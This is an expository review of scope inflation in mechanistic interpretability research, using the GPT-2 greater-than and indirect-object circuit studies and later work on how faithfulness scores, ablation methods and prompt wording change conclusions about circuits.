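# Scope inflation: from narrow task studies to general claims about model cognition

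## What is inferred from a narrow task study

A language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Researchers cannot test a model on every text, so they choose one kind of prompt (the text given to the model), measure the model's behaviour on it, and sometimes trace the internal computation behind that behaviour. They often publish conclusions about something broader, such as arithmetic, planning, truthfulness or reasoning. Scope inflation means stating a conclusion about more prompts, tasks, models or abilities than the evidence covers. The experiment may be faultless, but the inference from the prompts that were tested to those that were not is weak.

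Scope inflation arises in evaluation, where researchers score a model's answers from outside. It arises equally in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of how a model computes its output. Interpretability studies tend to use very simple prompts, which makes the step from evidence to conclusion easy to see.

### One sentence frame

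In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and recorded which two digits it predicted next. They generated all 10,000 sentences from one prompt template, "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", using 120 nouns for things that last (wars, dynasties, pilgrimages) and start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century.

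Their main measure adds up the probability that the model gives to years after the start year and subtracts the probability of all the others:

Σ p(y) for y > YY, minus Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

The result can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817, so the model clearly tends to date the end of a war after its start. At least eight claims could follow from that number.

| Scope | About this model | About language models |
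|---|---|---|
| These prompts | GPT-2 small favours later years when it completes this frame | Language models favour later years when they complete this frame |
| This task | It completes spans of years correctly, however one words them | They complete spans of years correctly, however one words them |
| This family of tasks | It favours a larger number wherever the context calls for one: years, prices, rising lists | They do the same |
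| This ability | It can compare numbers, or do elementary mathematics | They can compare numbers, or do elementary mathematics |

The 10,000 sentences cover the top left cell. The paper's subtitle mentions "mathematical abilities", which belongs in the bottom row, but the body is more careful and tests some of the claims in between. It tries a sentence in which an event starts in one year and ends in another, a price range for a luxury good, and a rising list of years. GPT-2 small favoured larger numbers in all three. It failed on "17YY is smaller than 17", where it repeated YY. When a sentence gave the end year of an event first and left the start year to fill in, the model still favoured later years, which is wrong. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical competence, and they named the small model and the simple task as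 limits on their conclusions. So the middle rows of the left column have some support and the bottom one has very little. The experiment provides no evidence for the right-hand column because it involved only one model.

### Why the tasks are narrow, and what that costs

Narrow tasks have two advantages. The right answers to a year-span sentence are known in advance, so nobody has to judge the output. Each sentence can also be paired with a copy that differs in only one detail, which isn't possible with an ordinary conversation. Hanna and colleagues made a second copy of their data in which they changed only the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that 1732 became 1701. Any difference in the model's internal activity between the paired sentences must then come from those two digits.

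*Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of when information inside a model becomes readable and when it begins to affect behaviour, defends its narrow tasks on similar grounds. Its four task families are contrasts between answer formats, the minimal design that keeps its measurements comparable across 192 units. In the same passage, it names open-ended writing and control over several turns of conversation as the settings where the question matters most. Narrow task studies commonly face this problem, since the conditions that permit a clean measurement are not the ones people want to know about.

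An experiment gives no information about the effects of varying what the experimenter holds fixed. Experimenters fix some things for technical convenience. GPT-2 processes a frequent year such as 1700 as a single unit of text and a rarer one as two, so Hanna and colleagues sensibly left out the single-unit years. Their result therefore concerns only years that the model splits in two.

The names given to datasets cause a less visible problem. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count an explanation as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. This does no harm within the experiment, but readers mistake the dataset for the ability it is named after, such as "greater-than". Barez and colleagues also criticize papers for cherry-picking examples on which a method does well and omitting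 the failures and the share of cases covered. Researchers also draw on a small set of tasks. The replication tasks in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) include greater-than, naming arguments in Python function documentation, matching brackets, and predicting indirect objects, the task performed by the field's best-known circuit. Repeated work on such tasks can produce very strong evidence about them, but it doesn't extend that evidence to other tasks.

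### The basic methods

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. In the year sentences, a handful of them carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

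*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The paper identified a group of internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for Texas, a word that the prompt does not contain.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. The year-span circuit consists of the attention heads that transmit the start year, plus four late perceptron blocks that raise the probability of years after it.

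Researchers find circuits by interfering with the model. In an ablation they remove a component's activity, for example by setting it to zero. In patching they replace it with activity from another prompt, a procedure that Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares to copying and pasting mental states. Suppose that the model is reading about a war that began in 1732, and the experimenter patches one block with its activity from the 1701 twin. If the block matters, the model will start to favour years such as 1715, which suit the twin and are wrong here. The effect is a subtraction:

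effect = score on the normal run − score on the patched run

Researchers commonly average a component's effect over the dataset. Averaging reduces noise but can hide a minority of prompts on which the component does nothing, so Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some threshold.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, run on its own, matches the behaviour of the full model. Hanna and colleagues gave their circuit the normal sentences and gave the rest of the model the same sentences with the start year changed to end in 01. The score was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6%. These are good results, but they cover only one sentence frame.

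A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in that activity to change what the model writes. An experimenter might add a direction associated with refusal and see whether the model now declines a harmless request.

A transfer test applies a circuit, probe or measure found on one set of inputs, unchanged, to another set. When Hanna and colleagues ran the year-span circuit on price ranges, it recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. On the rising list of years it recovered 67.8%, and adding one perceptron block and two attention heads raised that to 90.3%. Of these methods, the transfer test bears most directly on scope, because researchers can, and usually do, carry out the others using only the original dataset.

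A conclusion can also go beyond its evidence by claiming more than the method can show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal. A successful probe shows that one can decode refusal from a layer, but not whether the layer computes it. A successful intervention shows that changing the activity changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly warns that even when an attention head matters to behaviour and carries readable information, researchers still need matched interventions before they assign it a meaningful role. However, a stronger method does not by itself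 widen the scope of a finding, so even a flawless ablation on one sentence frame is evidence only about that frame.

### Existence, generality and inability

How much evidence a claim needs depends on its form. Under the rules for reading evidence in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), isolated failures do not count against "X can work", one sound counterexample refutes "X always works", and "X generally works" requires evidence of how often X works.

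An existence claim holds that a model can do something at least once, so one good case establishes it. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. Neither the low success rate nor the biased sample weakens an existence claim, but either would be a serious problem for a claim about what the model usually does. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that even a commercial model that its owner may alter or withdraw can supply an existence proof. A high score shows that some system reached that level, regardless of how the next version performs.

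Success on a narrow task can come from a different ability than the one the task was meant to test. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to sums. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans's correct answers proved that he could read faces, not that he could do arithmetic.

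A claim about what models do in general needs a sample of prompts as well as a sample of models. Ten thousand sentences from a single template cover many ways of filling that template, but only one of the possible templates. Sampling models is harder. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that describes a single case from research that draws conclusions about a population, and places interpretability in the second group because of its ambitions. But a model is the product of its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 therefore has no agreed basis for predicting which other models contain it.

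A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a claim that it lacks the ability needs evidence that the test was fair. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of grammar, which an experimenter can test in two ways. One is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and to a minimally altered ungrammatical one. The other is to show the model both sentences and ask which is grammatical. The second method also requires the model to answer questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so a small model might fail it but pass the first. Negative results from studies of a model's internals need the same caution. Barez and colleagues warn that low probe accuracy does not show that a property is absent. If researchers erase some information and the model's behaviour does not change, the model may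 still have used that information, since other pathways may serve the same function.

A narrow result can be inflated into a claim that a model has a general capability or that it lacks one. Mitchell quotes a group of AI scholars who object that companies test systems on narrow tasks and then make "sweeping claims" about reasoning or understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to critics who find a task that people can do and models cannot, and infer that the whole capability is missing. A careless reader of the greater-than study might conclude from the year spans that GPT-2 does mathematics, or from the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" that it cannot compare numbers. The second conclusion is as inflated as the first, but easier to refute, because one good case of success is enough.

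### The steps from prompts to a capacity

A general capacity is an ability that is expected to show up across many different tasks. To infer one from a set of filled-in sentences, a researcher has to take some or all of the following steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. From one prompt template to a task. The result has to survive a change of wording. If the circuit looks different under the new wording, the researcher must also find out whether the two circuits nonetheless do the same work.
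2. From small cases to large ones, as when a model solves a puzzle with three pieces and the conclusion covers puzzles with ten.
3. From one model to others, which differ in size, training data and much else.
4. From a labelled dataset to a concept. A probe that separates true from false statements about cities may have picked up truth, or only something that happens to distinguish those statements.
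5. From a model's reports in one experimental set-up to introspection. The experimenter plants a concept in the model's internal activity and asks whether it notices anything; a correct answer may or may not reflect a wider access to its own states.
6. From a test score to having or lacking an ability. This step depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability whose name it bears.

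## From one prompt template to a whole task

The best-known circuit in a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. If the prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

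While the year-span study used a single sentence template, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 for this one and filled them with common first names, places and objects. Each template came in two name orders, with the indirect object either first ("When Mary and John...") or second. But all 15 introduce two people together and then have one give something to the other (13 templates) or say something to the other (two templates). The study therefore covers only a small part of how English uses indirect objects.

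### The circuit and the algorithm

Wang and colleagues present the circuit as an implementation of a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Drop every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and these 26 fall into seven types. A head takes in more from some earlier positions than from others, and researchers say it "attends" to those positions.

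| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | They copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "and" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", they attend to that "and", which is another way of locating the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the end of the sentence, they attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from both |
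| Name mover heads | At the end of the sentence, they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | They lower the probability of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | They contribute little until an experimenter removes the name movers, and then most of them copy the name instead |

The last two types have no role in the algorithm. Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the backup heads. When they removed all the name movers at once, the model's score fell by only 5%.

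That score is the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two names:

logit difference = ln [ P(Mary) / P(John) ]

It averaged 3.56 in the full model, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of Mary.

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name, or away from a particular place in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in activity from sentences in which they had changed the name, its position or both. The resulting score was roughly

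2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each term is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted. Where the repeated name first stood therefore matters more than twice as much as which name it is. The three-step algorithm mentions only names, so it was a simplification from the start.

To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. They replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but use three different names instead of repeating one, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". On this test of faithfulness, the circuit scored 0.46 less than the full model, or 87% of the full model's score.

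Some of their own checks counted against the circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so the 87% is no reason to prefer the published circuit to that one. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two scores would fall by similar amounts. The scores did so for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect.

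Finally, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on passages in which both names recur. After introducing John and Mary, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original data. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that could not arise in their original data, and wrote that it was beyond the scope of their analysis.

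### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up the question at that point. Wang and colleagues had run only the full model on sentences with two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit on them as well, using 200 prompts of each kind:

- DoubleIO (IO for indirect object) puts "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that each name occurs twice.
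- TripleIO also adds "Mary sat on a bench" before the gift, so that Mary's name occurs three times and John's twice.

The algorithm drops every repeated name, which leaves no answer on a DoubleIO prompt. Taken literally, it also gives no answer on a TripleIO prompt. Nainani and colleagues interpret it there as dropping the most frequent name, which would make the answer "John". The algorithm should not output "Mary" under either interpretation.

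| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's score divided by the model's, so the ideal is 1. The full model's average odds drop with each extra "Mary", from about 33 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and then to just over 3 to 1. The circuit's score hardly changes. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit scores higher than it does on the original prompts, and more than twice as high as the full model.

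It is suspicious when part of a model outperforms the whole, and here the ablation was the cause. The circuit consists of heads at particular positions, and it includes the heads that detect repetition only at the second "John", which Wang and colleagues labelled S2. The original sentences repeated no other name, so no other position mattered. In a DoubleIO sentence "Mary" recurs too, but the path from the second "Mary" to the detecting heads is not in the circuit, so the experimenter replaces its activity with an average. This removes the information that makes the sentence hard, which is that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads now receive only the signal that "John" is repeated, so they suppress "John" and the name movers copy "Mary".

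Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, and they observed it in individual heads. In the full model, head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, with both counted from zero) attends about equally to the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually completes these sentences correctly.

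A researcher who had checked only whether the circuit still produced the right name would have reported an excellent result. The failure appears only when the circuit is compared with the full model on the same new prompts, and this matters for transfer tests in general.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new prompts to find out how the model handles them. They found the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit adds ten connections to the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit adds another ten, so the original connections make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits' connections. The added connections link each extra "Mary" to the heads that handle repetition, just as the old ones link the second "John". The new circuits score 1.62 and 0.97, much closer to the model's scores, for a faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.79.

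Both names now reach the S-inhibition heads, and word order partly determines which one the model suppresses. Both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary comes first, and one of the previous token heads, 2.2, attends mainly to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the mechanism to future work.

They conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", even though the explanation's prediction failed. The conclusion makes sense because they count the reuse of heads and connections as generalization. The model could have needed an entirely different circuit for the new prompt format, but it reused nearly all of the old one. The algorithm, which describes in words what those heads achieve together, is a separate claim, and it is wrong on these prompts. A better description would be that the model marks every repeated name and then favours one of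 them by a rule that nobody has fully worked out.

So the list of parts held up better than the explanation did. That is some help in deciding where to intervene in GPT-2 small, but not in predicting what the model will do with a new sentence, because the algorithm was supposed to supply that prediction. The evidence for reuse is also narrow. It comes from one model, and both variants keep the original frame and add only a short sentence or two about Mary. The paper's abstract suggests that circuits in large language models may be more general than researchers had recognised, but it generalises from a single circuit in a model from 2019.

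### How the score depends on the ablation

S2 hacking is an extreme case of a more common problem, which is that a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the procedure used to isolate it. The 87% score holds for one procedure, and other reasonable choices give quite different scores.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they ablated only heads. This left every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those missing from their diagram. Cutting the missing ones too brings the average score close to 150%, so the circuit as drawn exaggerates the model's preference for the right name. Averaging over about four sentences reproduces the 87%, and larger samples give higher scores. Sentences in which the indirect object comes second score systematically higher than the others, but pooling the two orders hides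 this difference.

The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average score by the model's average score. They could instead have computed the ratio for each prompt and averaged the ratios. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3.5 and 0.6. The first method gives 100%. The second gives 344%, because the circuit's score on the second prompt is six times the model's. In the real data, the ratios for some individual prompts exceed 10,000%.

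Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that such figures are mostly harmless. They define faithfulness through the change in a model's behaviour when one detail of the prompt changes:

faithfulness = (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full model's output)

They traced a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor score could not result from averaging over dissimilar prompts. Extreme scores still appeared, mainly on prompts where the full model's output hardly changed and the score's denominator was close to zero. The gap between circuit and model was usually small on those prompts. A bad score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence against a circuit.

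The choice of what replaces the ablated activity is harder to dismiss, because it changes the task the circuit has to perform. Setting the activity to zero removes everything, including the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to contain the parts that compute that information. Replacing the activity with its average over sentences with three names preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Neither method is wrong, but "the circuit for indirect objects" is an incomplete description unless it includes what replaced the activity in the rest of the model.

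### One circuit for each prompt

All the circuits so far are averages across prompts. Wang and colleagues pooled 15 wordings and two name orders, which would have hidden any differences between them. To look for such differences, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, took 3,000 prompts covering 15 wordings and both name orders, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. They did this in three open models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

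Their method, ACC++, needs no patching. It asks why a head attends where it does. If the head acts at position d and attends to position s, its raw attention score is a sum over channels:

score(d, s) = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s stand for the model's activity at the two positions, and the head's learned weights determine the directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ. Each earlier component writes a certain amount into each channel. ACC++ removes these contributions from the calculation, most important first, until the head would no longer attend to s. It treats the removed contributions as the cause of the attention, then repeats the procedure on the components that wrote them.

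Franco and colleagues measured how much each pair of circuits had in common and grouped the similar ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, the groups matched neither name order nor wording.

In GPT-2 small, head 9.9, one of the original name movers, copies the indirect object in both name orders, but very different signals direct it there in each. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses that feature to find the name. When the indirect object comes first, the feature doesn't help, and the head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure.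 Franco and colleagues admit that these labels are only suggestive, but the difference in the signals does not depend on them. That difference also fits the earlier studies, in which position mattered more than the name itself and the model did better on DoubleIO prompts with the indirect object first.

The wording effect in Pythia can come from an ordinary detail of the prompt. One template contains the word "to" twice, and on those prompts the model uses an extra path through two heads that identifies the "to" before the recipient. Describing the task as "find the name that isn't repeated" gives no reason to expect this path.

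The first version of the paper, a preprint from February 2026, stated boldly that there is no single circuit for the task in any of the three models. The later abstract, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) under the title *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, drops that sentence. It says that the circuits form well-defined clusters and that heads receive systematically different signals from one cluster to the next. The title also changed, from "Highly Interpretable" to "Interpretable". Boston University's publication list, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, records the paper as a technical report that also appeared at an ICML workshop.

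The authors softened the claim but did not withdraw the finding. They still report in the later text that GPT-2 uses different circuits for the two name orders. The new wording is better because "no single circuit" depends heavily on how finely one describes a circuit. GPT-2 small has 156 components (attention heads and perceptron blocks), 10,296 possible connections between them, and 658,944 combinations of a connection and a channel. Franco and colleagues compared circuits at the finest of these levels, and the clusters are weaker when only components or connections are used. Nainani and colleagues counted heads and connections and found near-total reuse. The two papers are compatible because the same heads can perform the task on different prompts while exchanging different signals.

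An extension to four languages supports this reading. Franco and colleagues translated some of the templates into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran them on mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and perceptron blocks were active in every language. The signals between them grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese the least distinct. The result therefore extends well beyond English for components, but the signals differ even when only the order of two names changes.

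### Rephrasing a prompt can change the circuit

Indirect objects might be a special case, but Wu and colleagues tested other tasks too. They ran GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on indirect objects, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement, where "The book on the table" needs a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts from various templates and found the most important connections for each prompt separately.

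In every case the circuits varied with the template. The clearest example was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. Noise alone doesn't explain this split. Circuit-finding methods can return different circuits for two samples of the same kind of prompt, but if that were the whole explanation, circuits within a group would differ as much as circuits from different groups.

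Wu and colleagues infer that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every template that might express the task. They also conclude that when researchers adjust a task circuit to improve or restrain a model's behaviour, the adjustment may fail on untested wordings. In one example, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

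Training did not easily solve this problem. Some researchers train sparse models, in which most of the weights are zero, and find that the circuits for a task become smaller. This could mean that sparsity forces a model to merge its separate circuits into one. Wu and colleagues tested this on two coding tasks, one about quotation marks and one about the keywords "else" and "elif". Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, and for the quotation-mark task the two increases were comparable. The overlap may have grown only because sparse models have fewer parts to use.

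They also argue that a model with several procedures for one task is less intelligent than it could be, on the theory that intelligence is a kind of compression. They assume, but do not test, that people use a single procedure for all the wordings they regard as one task. The abstract's claim that "LLMs may be inherently hard to steer" is a broad conclusion to draw from five small tasks, two small models and a set of specially trained sparse ones. The paper does provide good evidence for the narrower claim that, in these models, a circuit found on one template is a poor guide to the connections that matter on another.

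In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for individual examples across six tasks and seven models, and found that the circuits within a task share most of their components. This appears to contradict the preceding evidence, but they counted attention heads and perceptron layers, the coarse level at which Nainani and colleagues also found complete reuse. They also found that the shared components do not serve only that task. Ablating the circuit for one task damaged performance on another about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit did. Some circuits contained a smaller set of task-specific components, but these accounted for only a modest part of the performance.

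Li and Subramani object to the phrase "the circuit for the task" because they doubt that the circuit is specific to that task, whereas Wu and colleagues doubt that one circuit covers the whole task. If the same heads recur on every wording because the model needs them for almost everything, their recurrence is weak evidence of how the model handles indirect objects.

### What "the circuit for the task" can mean

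In the most modest sense, a task's circuit is the set of components that matter most, on average, over a stated set of prompts and under a stated ablation. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of that kind, and none of the later work overturns that finding. But Wu and colleagues observe that many studies also assume that a single circuit performs the task and that averaging over enough prompts will reveal it. Averaging over two name orders can produce a circuit that the model does not use in exactly that form on any single sentence.

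One response is to study something smaller than a whole task. Franco and colleagues propose studying clusters of similar prompts and representing each cluster by its most typical circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest. *Query Circuits*, another paper from ICML 2026, goes further and traces the flow of information for a single input. These methods avoid a misleading average across prompts, but they lose some of the generality that made circuits attractive. An explanation of how a model processes one sentence can't be used to predict how it processes another until someone shows that it applies to both.

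Wu and colleagues suggest instead redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would be useful if researchers could tell in advance which prompts belong together, but Wu and colleagues concede that they cannot yet do so. Until they can, the definition is circular, because prompts that engage a different circuit count as a different task. A failure to generalise can therefore never count against the claim that a task has a single circuit.

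It seems better to keep the ordinary notion of a task and say exactly which parts of the mechanism stay the same across its prompts. When GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, it uses the same attention heads and most of the same connections even if a sentence mentions Mary two or three times, but the signals change with the order of the names. The three-step algorithm describes what the model does when exactly one of the two names is repeated.

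Low overlap between two circuits' connections cannot settle whether the circuits do the same thing. Wu and colleagues found that greater-than circuits vary with the template, yet the year-span circuit that Hanna and colleagues found transferred well to price ranges.

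## When circuits that look different do the same work

Two circuits can share few connections and still carry out the same computation. Concluding from the small overlap that the model has two mechanisms can therefore be as inflated as claiming that one circuit covers a whole task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by holding a task fixed, changing only how common its words were, and checking whether the resulting circuits did different work.

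### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt in their task is a string of random words: a five-word prefix, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the prefix again. The model should then predict the target, just as it should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often words occur in the model's training text. A fifth set of prompts, the control, mixes the bands in proportion to word frequency. Since rare words tend to be longer, Bayat Makou and colleagues matched word lengths across the bands.

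The study covered five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (learned weights). It used ACDC to find circuits, an automated method that goes through a model's connections and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. Running ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

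J = shared connections / all distinct connections

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, there are 120 distinct connections, and the index is 80/120, or 0.67.

At first the circuits looked specialized. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on this index. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher could easily have reported from these results that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words.

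The transfer test gave a different result. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions.

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

In the largest model, the supposedly band-specific connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points elsewhere, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Connections that served only their own band would have an efficiency close to zero. The lowest figure was 81%, in the 70-million-parameter model, which struggles with the task anyway. The same number of random connections added only one to three points. When the search was repeated on new prompts from the same band, about nine in ten of the supposedly specific connections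 turned up in only one of the three circuits.

On their own, the connections common to all five conditions retain only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This shared core contains the previous token heads and induction heads expected to do the copying, both of which also appear in the indirect-object circuit.

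Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They took the model's internal activity at the end of one prompt and patched it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it did so about as often across bands as within one. They call the whole pattern "phantom specialization", in which the circuits differ in structure without a corresponding difference in what they compute.

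The connections found for a band still helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a small but statistically reliable advantage. It vanished when the experimenters set ablated activity to zero, so they attribute it to the original ablation method. But zero ablation reduces the larger models almost to chance, leaving little difference to detect, which weakens this evidence. When they used average activity instead, the advantage was not significant, but transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%. The experiments make a large specialization very unlikely but don't rule out a slight one.

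### Why one computation can have many circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1, so the output always equals X. Setting just one component to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still copies X. A method that discards unneeded components one at a time will therefore keep whichever of the two it tests last. The two possible circuits both reproduce the system perfectly, but they have no component in common.

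Large models have many redundant routes of this kind, so a slight difference between two sets of prompts can decide which one survives the pruning. The explanation of what a circuit does can also be ambiguous. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found many circuits with no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and more than one algorithm that matched the network's internal states perfectly. An explanation that agrees perfectly with a model's behaviour may therefore not be the only one that does.

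### What counts as being in the circuit

Suppose a circuit includes one connection from an attention head that also sends its output to forty other components. In an edge-level evaluation, the experimenter leaves normal activity on that connection and ablates the other forty. In a source-level evaluation, all forty-one connections carry normal activity because the head belongs to the circuit.

Evaluating a circuit at the edge level or the source level can give very different results. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions at both levels. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The smallest gap, in the smallest model, was 22 points. This circuit was deliberately incomplete, so a complete one might not gain as much. But the figures show that a source-level score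 can make a circuit look complete when it lacks most of the necessary connections. The error can also go the other way, as with the published indirect-object circuit, which scored higher once researchers cut the connections it leaves out.

### A case with two real mechanisms

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could detect a difference that exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two routes to an answer. The first symbol of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorized in training. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing perceptron blocks damaged only the memorized answers. This established, without any circuit search, that the six models had two mechanisms.

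| Measure | Word-frequency bands | Two known routes |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, repeated searches in one condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard index, different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | about −6% |

The same procedure thus detected a real difference, but in small models designed to have one. It might not detect two competing mechanisms in a model trained on ordinary text.

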